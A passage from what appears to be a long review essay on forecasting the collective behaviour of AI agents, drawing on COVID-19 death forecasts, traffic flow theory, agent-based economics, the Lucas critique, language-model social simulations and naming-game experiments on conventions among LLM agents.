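| UMass-MechBayes | Epidemic equations | 0.63 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | GLEaM | 0.77 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical extrapolation | 0.78 |
| Baseline | Repeats last week's deaths | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Epidemic equations | 1.37 |

Models that used epidemic equations ranked near both the top and the bottom of the table, so having a mechanism did not guarantee accuracy. Nine of the 27 other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble was the only forecast that beat the baseline in every location, though it was rarely the best for a particular state and week. Its 95 percent ranges contained the outcome 90 percent of the time, more often than those of most single models. The table mainly compares aggregate models with each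 other, so it doesn't show whether simulating individuals would have done better.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, and their error at that horizon was roughly three to four times as large as at one week. The models also did badly at turning points, predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Policies and behaviour kept changing, and only seven of the 28 models made explicit assumptions about such changes. Even so, deaths are probably easy to forecast, since they follow reported cases by some weeks. A forecaster of AI agents has a similar advantage only if some early signal precedes the outcome.

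### Density and flow on a road

Traffic engineers describe a road by its density $k$, in cars per kilometre, and its flow $q$, in cars per hour. Flow is density times speed. In the simplest model, speed falls in a straight line from 100 km/h on an empty road to zero at 120 cars per kilometre, when the road is completely jammed:

$$q = 100\,k\left(1 - \frac{k}{120}\right)$$

Flow peaks at 60 cars per kilometre, where 3,000 cars an hour pass at 50 km/h. Beyond that density, each additional car reduces the flow. The flow is 2,250 cars an hour both at 30 cars per kilometre, where drivers travel at 75 km/h, and at 90, where they travel at 25 km/h. A forecaster who knows only the flow therefore cannot tell whether the road is clear or congested, but one who knows the density can work out both speed and flow.

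In the mid-1950s Michael Lighthill and Gerald Whitham, and independently Paul Richards, combined this curve with the fact that cars do not appear or vanish between junctions. If $x$ is the position along the road, then

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = 0$$

The boundary between two stretches of traffic moves at a speed equal to the difference in flow divided by the difference in density. Suppose traffic at 30 cars per kilometre runs into a stationary queue. The flow drops from 2,250 cars per hour to 0 while the density rises from 30 to 120 cars per kilometre, so the tail of the queue moves backwards at 2,250/90, or 25 km/h. This forecast requires the present densities and the flow-density curve, but no information about individual drivers.

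### Jams without a bottleneck

The Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model assumes that drivers immediately adopt the speed that suits the local density. In the model, a small disturbance on an evenly filled road never grows, so a jam needs an outside cause, such as a slip road or a closed lane. In an experiment published in 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres long and asked the drivers to keep a steady speed. The cars ran evenly for about ten minutes before a jam formed spontaneously, as Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*.

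Several of the same researchers then varied the density on a 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013), traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars and jammed with 32 or more. With 28 to 30 cars, traffic could either flow freely or jam at the same density. The tipping point was therefore between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. The researchers compared this with about 25 cars per kilometre on a real expressway, where drivers go three times as fast and need three times the gap.

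Density alone did not determine how the traffic behaved. On the first day, the drivers were extremely cautious, and speeds did not become more uneven even with 40 cars on the track. The researchers left those crowded sessions out of the main analysis, but they are useful to a forecaster because they suggest that the same number of cars on the same road can behave differently when drivers respond differently.

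Car-by-car models explain such jams through that response. In the optimal velocity model, which Masako Bando and colleagues introduced in 1995, a driver with a gap $h$ to the car ahead aims for a speed $V(h)$ and adjusts towards it at a rate $a$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,[V(h) - v]$$

Uniform flow is unstable if $V'(h)$, the change in target speed per metre of gap, is greater than $a/2$. At $a$ = 1 per second, jams can form if losing one metre of gap lowers the target speed by more than half a metre per second. Drivers who react late have to brake harder than the car in front, so the disturbance grows as it moves back through the traffic. The model is a measured-response model if researchers estimate $V$ and $a$ from real drivers. Car-by-car models can also represent lane changes, traffic lights, slow lorries and individual journeys. An aggregate model can produce spontaneous jams too, but it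 has to treat average speed as a separate variable instead of calculating it from density.

### One curve for a city district

A city has thousands of junctions, but its traffic can follow a simple curve when averaged over a whole district. *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams* (Geroliminis and Daganzo, 2008) used data from 500 road detectors and 140 taxis in about ten square kilometres of central Yokohama. At a single detector, flow varied widely for the same occupancy (the share of time that a car is over the detector). When the researchers averaged over all the detectors, this variation nearly disappeared. Flow peaked when average occupancy was 0.3 and average speed was about 13 km/h. This was true in the morning and evening, and on both a weekday and a weekend day, even though people were making different journeys.

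Throughout the day, the rate at which cars left the area was also proportional to the average flow inside it. A traffic authority that counts the cars in the district can therefore predict how quickly they will clear, and can hold some back at the edge before the district passes its peak flow. It still has to forecast how many people will set out. The same researchers had first found such a curve in car-by-car simulations of San Francisco, so simulations helped to establish the method.

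In *Properties of a well-defined macroscopic fundamental diagram for urban traffic*, Geroliminis and Sun (2011) investigated why the Yokohama curve has so little scatter. Congestion in the district was uneven, but its distribution across the streets was the same whenever the average occupancy was the same. On the freeways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, the distribution could differ at the same average occupancy, and flow depended on whether congestion was building up or clearing. The average left out where the congestion was, much as the count of claim-holders on the ring of four assistants left out which assistants were next to each other.

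### What carries over to AI agents

Traffic and epidemic models account for every car or person. A car that enters a road must still be there or have left, and a person who leaves the susceptible group must move into another. Forecasters can account for the work that AI agents submit to a server in the same way, provided they also count work that fails. *HiveMind* (2026), a study of coding agents that share a service, notes that an agent typically cannot recover when a call fails partway through a session, which may already have used hundreds of thousands of tokens. Claims are harder to account for, because copies of them also persist in the articles and memories described earlier. The number of agents is not fixed either, because an operator can start thousands of copies of an agent in a day. Researchers have begun to fit epidemic equations to misbehaviour among AI agents, and these equations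 have to allow for a changing number of agents.

Contacts between AI agents are easier to measure than contacts between people, because the operator of a platform can log every message and request, while an epidemiologist has to infer who met whom from surveys and travel data. Outsiders without those logs may know less about the agents than a traffic engineer with a few hundred detectors knows about a city's traffic.

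Stable behaviour is the least certain of these advantages. The Yokohama curve held from one day to the next because the streets, signals and driving habits stayed the same. A language model's response to a given prompt may be more stable than the behaviour of frightened people in a pandemic, but only until the model is updated. A density-flow curve for AI agents would therefore need to include a date and a model version.

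The nearest thing to such a curve comes from the servers that run the agents. A server keeps its earlier work on an agent's text in memory, so it only has to process the new text when the agent returns from using a tool. With too many agents, the server discards this work before the agents return and has to redo it. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that redoing work took up 49 percent of the running time in a large deployment of agents based on the model DeepSeek-V3. Once the servers were overloaded, adding agents lowered total output, as adding cars does on a congested road. Limiting the number of active agents, like holding cars back at the edge of a district, raised output up to fourfold.

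In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) measured the curve directly, recording how fast a server completes agent sessions at each number of sessions in progress. They then sent in 200 extra sessions within a minute, at loads the server could otherwise handle. In all 30 runs the server became stuck redoing discarded work and was still stuck two hours later, while matching runs without the burst stayed healthy. Like the ring road with 28 to 30 cars, the server had two possible states at the same load. A cap on simultaneous sessions, set near the peak of the measured curve, kept the server from getting stuck in all 30 runs that used it.

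With $n$ sessions in progress, new ones arriving at rate $\lambda$ and a measured completion rate $\mu(n)$, the obvious aggregate model is

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \lambda - \mu(n)$$

It predicted the congested state poorly. On average, the backlog grew at about two thirds of the predicted rate, because the stuck server was mostly handling sessions in their early steps, which have less text to reprocess. The number of sessions alone therefore did not determine the amount of work. A model that also tracks how far sessions have progressed predicted the average length of the text to within 3 percent in 50 of 57 stuck runs. The researchers made most of these checks after the runs, but in four runs whose outcomes they had not yet seen, the model met four of five targets set in advance.

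The test sessions consisted of random text and randomly timed pauses, so the curve describes a server under load and not the choices of agents. Real agents may retry, switch to another tool or give up when a service slows down, and each reaction would change the curve. Experiments have examined how agents compete for a scarce resource, but no one appears to have published a density-flow relation for deployed agents that share websites, search engines or other tools and can react to congestion.

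## The dispute over agent-based models, from economics to simulated AI societies

Epidemiologists and traffic engineers use equations alongside simulations of individuals, and mostly disagree about which suits a given question. The disagreement is more fundamental in economics and sociology, where some researchers think that nobody can explain an aggregate social outcome without simulating the people who produce it, while others think that a modeller can make such a simulation produce almost any outcome. Language models have revived the dispute because they make it easy to simulate people who talk, remember and plan.

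### Growing a pattern to explain it

Joshua Epstein, who builds artificial societies on computers, coined the motto of the case for simulation in his 1999 essay *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." To grow a pattern, a researcher writes rules for individuals, lets them interact and checks whether the pattern appears.

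The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of household live on a grid, and a household moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Every household would be content in a mixed area, but each move changes the neighbourhoods the household leaves and enters. This can push others to move, and the grid separates into blocks of one kind. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, note that Schelling worked this out without a computer, to make the point that segregation does not require strong racial bias. They also recount an older argument for simulation by the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who argued in 1963 that a program will not run if it lacks a mechanism the theory needs, whereas a verbal theory can leave the mechanism out.

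Many models of national economies replace all households with one "representative individual", who earns the average income and makes the average choice. The economist Alan Kirman criticized this alternative to agent-based models in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that a crowd of rational people need not behave like any single rational person. Even if a representative fits past data, it may react to a change differently from the people it stands for. He also described a case in which the representative prefers one of two situations although everyone it represents prefers the other.

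Suppose half of all households spend 90 percent of any extra income and the other half spend 10 percent. A representative household that averages the two groups spends 50 percent, so a model based on it forecasts 50 million euros in extra spending when the government hands out 100 million. That forecast is right if the money is divided evenly among all households. But extra spending is 90 million if only the first half receives the money, and 10 million if only the second half does. A forecaster who replaces a mixed population of AI assistants with one average assistant has the same problem when an update reaches only one company's models.

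### Too many ways to be right

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* why many social scientists remained unconvinced by agent-based models. A model that represents each person needs a rule for everything the person does. Data seldom determine those rules, so modellers often chose ones that seemed sensible to them. With enough adjustable rules, a model can match nearly any record of the past.

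Checking which rules matter can take a huge number of simulation runs. Trying ten values for each of three parameters means testing 1,000 combinations, and twelve parameters would mean testing a trillion. Interacting agents can also amplify small differences in the starting state, which makes results hard to reproduce. Larooij and Törnberg recount that researchers who tried to replicate published models almost never succeeded, and that some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

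Another objection is that a model can reproduce a pattern perfectly without identifying its actual cause. Schelling's rules produce segregated blocks, but so would mortgage lenders who refuse to lend in certain districts. Growing a pattern in a simulation shows only that the simulated mechanism is sufficient to produce it. Epstein accepted this, claiming that growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it but not sufficient.

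Aggregate models have the same weakness. Rahmandad and Sterman fitted epidemic equations to simulated outbreaks, and the equations matched the totals with distorted parameters. If two mechanisms predict the same future, a forecaster doesn't need to know which is at work until someone intervenes. In the case of segregation, the effects of letting households move freely or regulating lenders depend on which of the two explanations is correct.

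### Random traders and a simulated Austria

Two well-known studies suggest how much individual detail a forecast needs. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that named random prices. In a double auction, buyers and sellers call out prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. The programs could not bid more than an item was worth to them as buyers or ask for less than its cost as sellers. These markets captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as markets of business students. Without the constraint, the share was far lower in some markets.

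The reason is mostly that the total gain depends on who trades and not on the price. If an item is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60, their trade creates a gain of 40 at any price between the two. The constraint rules out trades that lose money. It also favours the buyers who value the item most and the sellers with the lowest costs, because more of their random prices are acceptable to someone.

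Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the random traders' average price comes close to the theoretical price only if the supply and demand curves are roughly mirror images. With other curves, the random traders' average price is wrong in a predictable way, while human traders still find the theoretical price. A forecaster could therefore ignore the traders' reasoning when predicting the total gains from trade, but not when predicting prices.

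At the other extreme of detail, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated the Austrian economy with millions of households, firms and other agents. They built the model from national accounts, tables of what industries buy from each other, and census and business records. They compared its forecasts of growth, inflation and other economy-wide measures with those of two standard kinds of model. One kind, vector autoregression, extrapolates several economic series from their past values. The other derives the measures from the choices of households and firms that plan ahead rationally. The agent-based model was competitive with both, and the researchers describe it as the first of its kind to achieve this.

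Critics had called agent-based models unfit for forecasting, so matching the standard models is a real achievement, but it doesn't justify the extra work for someone who wants only next year's growth rate. The added detail is useful for other questions, such as the effects of Austria's COVID-19 lockdowns, which the researchers also forecast. The lockdowns closed some industries and left others open, so a model without industries could not have represented them. The simulated firms are quite simple and predict growth and inflation by extrapolating past totals, so some of the model's accuracy may come from these aggregate forecasts. A forecaster of AI agents would have no data comparable to Austria's national accounts to start from.

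### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas published *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, which questions whether a relation fitted to past totals can predict the effects of a new policy. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People decide partly on the basis of what they expect, including what they expect the government to do.
2. A relation fitted to past totals therefore describes decisions that people made under past policies.
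3. A new policy changes what people expect, and so changes their decisions.
4. The fitted relation may then fail, however well it fitted the past.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that surprise inflation lowers unemployment because it makes hiring look profitable. If $u$ is unemployment, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect, all in percent, the true relation might be

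$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For years people expect 2 percent inflation. A statistician who does not observe expectations will then find that $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ is an excellent fit for unemployment $u$ and inflation $\pi$. A government concludes from the equation that 6 percent inflation would cut unemployment to 3 percent, and adopts 6 percent inflation as policy. Unemployment does fall to 3 percent at first, but once people expect 6 percent inflation, it returns to 5 percent and the country is left with higher inflation. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries.

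The critique does not imply that every fitted relation will fail. The third premise is false for a change that people ignore, and some relations hold whatever anybody decides, such as the rule that cars entering a road must either leave it or still be on it. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) overstates the critique by summarising it as the claim that historical data alone can never predict the effects of a new policy.

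Simulating individuals does not by itself protect a model from Lucas's criticism. A rule that households spend 80 percent of their income, estimated from past data, is as vulnerable to a change in policy as a curve fitted to national totals. Lucas wanted economists to model things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to derive behaviour from those. But nobody can observe preferences directly, and many of the models economists then built relied on the representative individual that Kirman criticised.

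### Measuring the agents again

The critique applies to AI agents with little change. Suppose the site where the 10,000 assistants post announces that it will suspend any account that repeats a false claim. Past curves describe assistants that had not seen the announcement, so they will overestimate how far the next claim spreads if the announcement makes the assistants more careful.

Forecasters of AI agents can answer Lucas's objection in a way that economists cannot, by adding the announcement to an assistant's prompt and measuring its response again, as they would after a model update. Unlike Lucas's own remedy, this does not require them to know the assistant's preferences or assume that they are stable.

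The reply depends on using the right prompt. In Itkin's economy, built from household decisions made by DeepSeek, describing the same inflation figure in more dramatic language changed the correlation between unemployment and inflation from −0.43 to +0.04. The wording mattered little when the prompt asked the model to reason first. Small errors in reconstructing a prompt could therefore affect the results as much as the policy under study, at least when agents answer without reasoning first.

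The measurements also have to cover the conditions that the new policy creates. If the forecaster has measured responses only when up to 20 percent of posts repeat a claim, and the policy raises that share to 60 percent, the forecast is an extrapolation. The forecaster can fix this by running the simulation, measuring responses under the conditions it predicts, and running it again with the new measurements. Memory is harder to account for. A single query gives an assistant's first reaction to the announcement, but after a month the assistant may have stored notes about which accounts the site actually suspended. Measuring its later reaction requires giving it a realistic history.

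Finally, the agents have human owners, some of whom will respond to the announcement by rewriting their assistants' instructions, switching to another model or leaving the site. Nobody can query those owners 200 times with one number changed, so Lucas's argument still applies to their part of the response.

### Societies of language models

A full simulation seems to avoid most of these difficulties, because every agent reads the new policy and reacts to the other agents' reactions, but it requires a lot of computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a large simulation as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one. According to Itkin, a single run with 1,000 agents can cost up to tens of dollars and take up to tens of hours. The best-known simulators make the trade-off in different ways.

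In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated a million users of a site like X. The run covered three simulated hours in 60 three-minute steps and took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors. Each ordinary user had a 1 percent chance of being active in each step, so about 55 percent of them never did anything during the run. In the simulation, false stories prompted more posts than true ones on the same topics, but the researchers had no real population of that size to compare with.

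Their comparison with real data was much smaller. They took 198 posts that had spread on Twitter, each among 100 to 700 users, and gave the simulated users the real ones' profiles, contacts and daily habits. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30 percent on average. Posts reached about the right number of people, but the chains of reposts were too short. The agents also went along with each other's opinions more than people do. When a comment on a simulated Reddit started with one dislike, agents tended to add more, while people tended to correct the score upwards.

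Population size also affected the results. When the researchers posted false statements with one initial like or dislike, 100 agents showed no herding. With 10,000 agents, the posts that started with a dislike drew clearly more disagreement. Testing only a small group would have missed this effect, which is a reason to simulate at full scale or use a method that can be extended to it.

*Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes AgentSociety, a simulated city whose agents have homes, jobs, social ties and psychological states that motivate their behaviour. The developers simulated five million interactions and studied polarisation, inflammatory messages, a basic income and a hurricane. They report that the outcomes agree with findings from real societies. Such agreement is a better test of an effect's direction than of its size.

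*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated an economy of 100 households over 240 months. Each month, the researchers gave the language model GPT-3.5 a household's age, job, wage, savings and taxes, along with current prices, and used its output to set how willing the household was to work and how much of its money it spent. After the first few years, inflation mostly stayed within 5 percent of zero, while under older rule-based models in the same simulated market it sometimes swung by more than 20 percent. When the researchers added a sentence about the national emergency of March 2020 to the prompt, unemployment rose sharply, as it had in reality.

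GPT-3.5's training data almost certainly covered the pandemic's effect on jobs, so this apparent success in forecasting a shock cannot show whether the model predicted people's reactions or recalled them. The size of the simulated increase also did not match the data. Li and colleagues say that their results reproduce known regularities and that accurate forecasting remains a goal.

### Querying a few typical agents

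Chopra and colleagues simulated all 8.4 million inhabitants of New York City during the pandemic with a framework called AgentTorch. Many simulated New Yorkers shared the same age group, sex, income bracket and borough, so the language model would have received identical prompts for them. The researchers instead asked the model three times about each type of person, for example whether someone of this age and income would go to work given the current number of cases. They used the share of "yes" answers as a probability and drew each person's decision at random from it. About 400 queries produced one weekly decision for everybody.

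This is close to a measured-response model, except that the queries continue during the run because the prompt includes the simulated number of cases. Three yes-or-no answers give only a crude estimate of the probability, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The resulting changes in the workforce correlated positively with official statistics in three of the five boroughs.

The researchers also fitted three forecasting methods to data from the same period and compared their forecasts of infections and unemployment. The two methods that used a language model could each make up to 300 queries per step. The errors are mean squared errors, so large misses count heavily.

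| Who decides | Simulated people | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, once per type | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| Language model, once per person | 300, scaled up to the city | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Simple rules applied to the whole city beat individually queried agents covering a tiny part of it. A forecaster limited to a few hundred queries should evidently use them to measure typical responses rather than to make a small population more lifelike. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether language models are worth using at all, because nobody in the rule-based version reacted to the epidemic by staying at home, and a single hand-written rule for that might have closed much of the gap. The comparison also included no aggregate model, and Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the language model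 may know about events after the simulated dates.

Itkin confirmed that querying by type works for the decision to isolate, which depends on information everybody shares. The method does not work for infections, which spread through particular contacts. A well-mixed model overestimated the peak, mainly because real contacts cluster.

### How well researchers have validated them

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that simulate human behaviour with interacting language-model agents. In 22 of them, the only main validation technique was subjective, such as judging whether the agents seemed believable or whether the outcome resembled a known social pattern. Fifteen of those used no other validation. Some studies asked a language model to judge whether the agents were realistic. None varied the parameters enough to establish which ones mattered, and most reported a single run.

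The studies that did use real data often used it to check the wrong thing. For example, a simulation of a social network may be meant to show how a recommendation system affects polarisation. If its developers check only that the posts read like real ones, they learn little about whether the simulated users react to one another as people do. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models probably make the old problems worse, because they add a component that nobody can fully explain and make repeated runs more expensive.

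Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They cite a study in which GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, after correction for measurement error. In another study, simulated versions of 1,052 people, based on long interviews, matched their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. These results are impressive, but they concern individuals and averages and do not test a population that interacts for many rounds, in which small errors can grow.

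Anthis and colleagues list five obstacles to simulating people with language models. The models' answers are too uniform, misrepresent some groups, and are skewed toward pleasing the user. The models also reach humanlike answers through processes unlike people's, and they may fail in unfamiliar situations. The paper illustrates the uniformity with an experiment in which players choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. People choose many different numbers, with a median of 17, while language models almost always choose 19 or 20.

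Most of these objections are much weaker when the population being simulated consists of AI agents. If nearly all of 10,000 real assistants would choose 19 or 20, a simulation in which they do so is accurate. The herding that made OASIS a poor model of Reddit users might make it a better model of a site for AI agents. But the forecaster needs to use the same language model as the real agents. *Shachi* (2025) reran EconAgent with several other models and found that each produced its own economic pattern.

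The forecaster also needs the assistants' real prompts and memories. The assistants' tools and surroundings, including the other agents they deal with, can change the forecast too, even if the model is exactly right.

Itkin's example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents that a team at Stanford and Google built in 2023. News of a party there reached 13 of the agents, and five attended. Itkin measured how readily DeepSeek would pass on the invitation and simulated the spread. With about six acquaintances per agent, the news reached 11.4 agents on average and 4.5 attended, close to the original result. But the same measured response gave different forecasts depending on who knew whom. The news reached about seven agents with four acquaintances each, about 19 with ten, and all 25 if everybody could talk to everybody.

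Markets provide a second example. TwinMarket is a simulated stock market in which language-model investors produce the sudden large price moves seen in real markets. Itkin measured how DeepSeek and GPT-4o trade and found familiar habits, such as following trends and copying peers. When Itkin put the measured traders into a simple market, large price moves did not appear when trades had a moderate effect on prices, but they did when that effect was made stronger. The outcome therefore depended on the market's rules as well as the traders' responses, as it did with Gode and Sunder's random traders.

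### Two regularities in EconAgent

Li and colleagues supported EconAgent mainly by showing that it reproduced two textbook regularities. One was the Phillips curve, with a correlation of −0.619 between unemployment and wage growth. The other was Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. The rule-based models produced a Phillips curve with the wrong sign. Itkin rebuilt the simulated economy to test whether each regularity depends on the households' behaviour at all.

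Okun's law does not. In EconAgent, a household that works produces 168 units of goods a month, one for each hour, and a household that does not work produces none. With $N$ households and an unemployment rate of $u$, monthly output is

$$168\,N\,(1-u)$$

Output therefore has to fall when unemployment rises, whatever the reason. Itkin replaced the language model with a fair coin toss that decides each month whether a household works. The correlation was −0.998, even stronger than with the language model, probably because unemployment then stays close to 50 percent. At the low rates in the original simulation, the same change in jobs can be a small or a large percentage change in unemployment, which weakens the correlation. Reproducing Okun's law in this simulation is therefore no evidence that the households are realistic.

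The Phillips curve does depend on behaviour. Wages and prices in EconAgent respond to the gap between the demand for goods and the stock of goods. If demand is 120 units and the stock is 100, the gap is 20/120, or about 17 percent. Prices then rise by a random percentage of up to a tenth of that gap, and wages by up to a twentieth. These rules don't link wages directly to employment, so the link must come from households' decisions.

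Itkin's substitute for a household has 12 parameters. Six determine the probability of working and six the share of money spent, based on the household's situation, the interest rate and inflation. Itkin first fitted it to the decisions of a teacher policy, apparently written by hand, whose households work more when prices are rising, so that low unemployment coincides with rising prices and wages. The substitute gave a correlation of −0.569 ± 0.138, which is within the noise of the published −0.619, although Itkin did not use the published value in the fitting. The correlation vanished when the teacher's willingness to work did not depend on prices.

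This shows that one simple habit is enough to produce the curve, but not that GPT-3.5 had that habit. Itkin then used real decisions by DeepSeek, which cost 44 cents for 3,000 and 67 cents for 6,000. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, the correlation was −0.665, again close to the published value. Other models gave stronger correlations, and no set-up reproduced −0.619 reliably. Itkin therefore treats the exact value as specific to a particular model and prompt.

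The experiment also bears on the old objection that several mechanisms can fit one total. Itkin tried three:

- households that work more when prices rise could produce correlations down to −0.80;
- a mechanism that worked through spending got no further than about −0.43;
- a mechanism in which employment feeds back on the willingness to work gave the wrong sign.

Only the first mechanism can reach the published figure, so a single aggregate statistic can sometimes rule out other mechanisms. Li and colleagues had attributed their Phillips curve to households spending less when unemployment is high, but Itkin's results cast doubt on whether that would be enough. Both the work and spending mechanisms fit weaker correlations, where a second statistic, such as whether spending rises or falls with unemployment, would distinguish them.

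The correlation also depended on population size. With responses fitted to DeepSeek's direct answers, it strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, since chance variation averages out in a larger population. A match with a published number at one size could therefore be a coincidence, and a forecaster should check how the total changes with size. Itkin also found that the substitute needed at least four inputs per decision to reach an acceptable error, however many queries were made. With four, one or two thousand decisions were enough.

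### Hybrids of simulation and averages

In a simulation with thousands of agents, no agent can read everything, so the simulation has to select what each one reads. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mean field, but represents it as text. One language model writes a short summary of what the population is doing, a second reads the summary and a person's profile and writes that person's post, and the first then updates the summary. The amount each agent reads does not grow with the population, but every post still needs a query.

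The researchers tested this on discussions of real events on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They measured the mismatch between simulated and real posts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The mismatch was 0.97 when agents saw only their profile and the topic. Adding the summary reduced it to 0.65, and further training on real discussions reduced it to 0.51. Showing agents the most recent or most popular posts instead of the summary gave a mismatch of about 1.28, worse than showing them only their profile and the topic.

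Larger language models did worse. With the summary but without extra training, the mismatch was 0.65 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.65 for GPT-4o mini, whose simulated people were too alike. Among the trained versions, one without the summary was the best at predicting the exact words of the next post, but its mismatch with the population's behaviour over time was more than 50 percent higher.

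In one case, a rumour about the hurdler Liu Xiang, the researchers made forecasts from four points in time, and the later ones were more accurate. The forecast from step 70 put the rumour's share of posts at 0.645, and the actual figure was 0.643. They also simulated three attempts to stop the rumour and found that one was followed by a rebound while two were not. Nobody carried out those interventions, so this result can't be checked against a real outcome.

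*Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) shows that over long runs, the written summary tends to entrench whatever opinion is ahead. Suppose the agents' posts favour the majority by two percentage points more than its current share, and the summary understates the majority by at most half a point. Then the majority's expected share grows by at least 1.5 points per step, and reversals of opinion become rare. The proof assumes this lean towards the majority without showing that language models have it, but the summary method did miss turning points in the data.

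Zhang and colleagues added a component that tracks the share of people in each state of opinion as numbers, and gave those numbers to the agents along with the summary. Over short runs this reduced the mismatch only slightly, from 0.049 to 0.045. Over full discussions the mismatch fell from 1.25 to 0.31, and for events in which opinion reversed, from 1.64 to 0.54. Part of the gain came from training the new component on forecasts of several steps at a time, so that it learned to cope with its own errors. Without that training, the mismatch over full discussions rose to 0.88, a larger increase than removing any other part they tested caused. The component is itself an aggregate model, because it forecasts the shares of opinion rather than the posts of particular people.

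## Experiments on conventions and majority-following

In experiments on agreement among AI agents, the agents represent only themselves, and the experimenters know every agent's prompt and memory. Measured-response models are most likely to predict well under these conditions. Most of the language models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact numbers probably do not hold for current ones.

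### The naming game

The naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995, is a standard model of how a population settles on a convention. Each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. At each step, a random speaker says one word from its list to a random listener. If the word is on the listener's list, both agents delete all their other words. If it isn't, the listener adds it. For example, suppose the speaker has words A and B, and the listener has B and C. If the speaker says B, both keep only B. If it says A, the listener's list grows to A, B and C. Eventually all the agents use the same word, even though none of them sees the whole population or tries to bring it into agreement.

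Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for language models:

1. The program picks two agents at random from a population of 24.
2. Each agent's prompt lists the permitted words (usually ten letters, in random order) and the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points won or lost.
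3. The two agents choose a word at the same time.
4. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ.
5. Both agents add the interaction to their memories and drop the oldest one if the memory is full.

All memories start empty. The prompt describes a game against a single partner and never mentions a population.

### Group bias without individual bias

The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Populations of all four models agreed on a letter, and all but Llama 2 did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds.

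Some letters won much more often than others. When agents could use the whole alphabet, A always won, because most agents chose it from the start. But groups also favoured certain letters even when their individual members did not. Llama 3.1, offered only Q and M, chose M 50.8 percent of the time with an empty memory, which is indistinguishable from an even split in 10,000 trials. After one interaction, it nearly always repeated its letter if the two agents had matched and switched if they hadn't, so the two letters were still about equally common.

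The symmetry broke at the third choice. An agent that had played M and then Q, and whose partners had played the other letter both times, went back to M 85 percent of the time. An agent with the reverse history went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Across all histories, the share choosing M rose to 56 percent. Each extra success with M then put more Ms into other agents' memories, which made them more likely to choose M too.

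Flint Ashery and colleagues also let populations settle on one letter and then introduced committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 percent for Llama 2. This share was larger when the population had settled on the letter the group dynamics favoured. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. In an earlier, similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent.

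Later models differ just as much, so the human figure is a poor guide to AI agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that two models tipped when 20 percent of the agents were committed, five needed 30 percent or more, and two never tipped at any share tested. Another two formed no convention that a minority could overturn.

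### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may only be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. They showed the prompt to 14 language models. Most recognised the game as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat the same choice, and many predicted that the players would converge.

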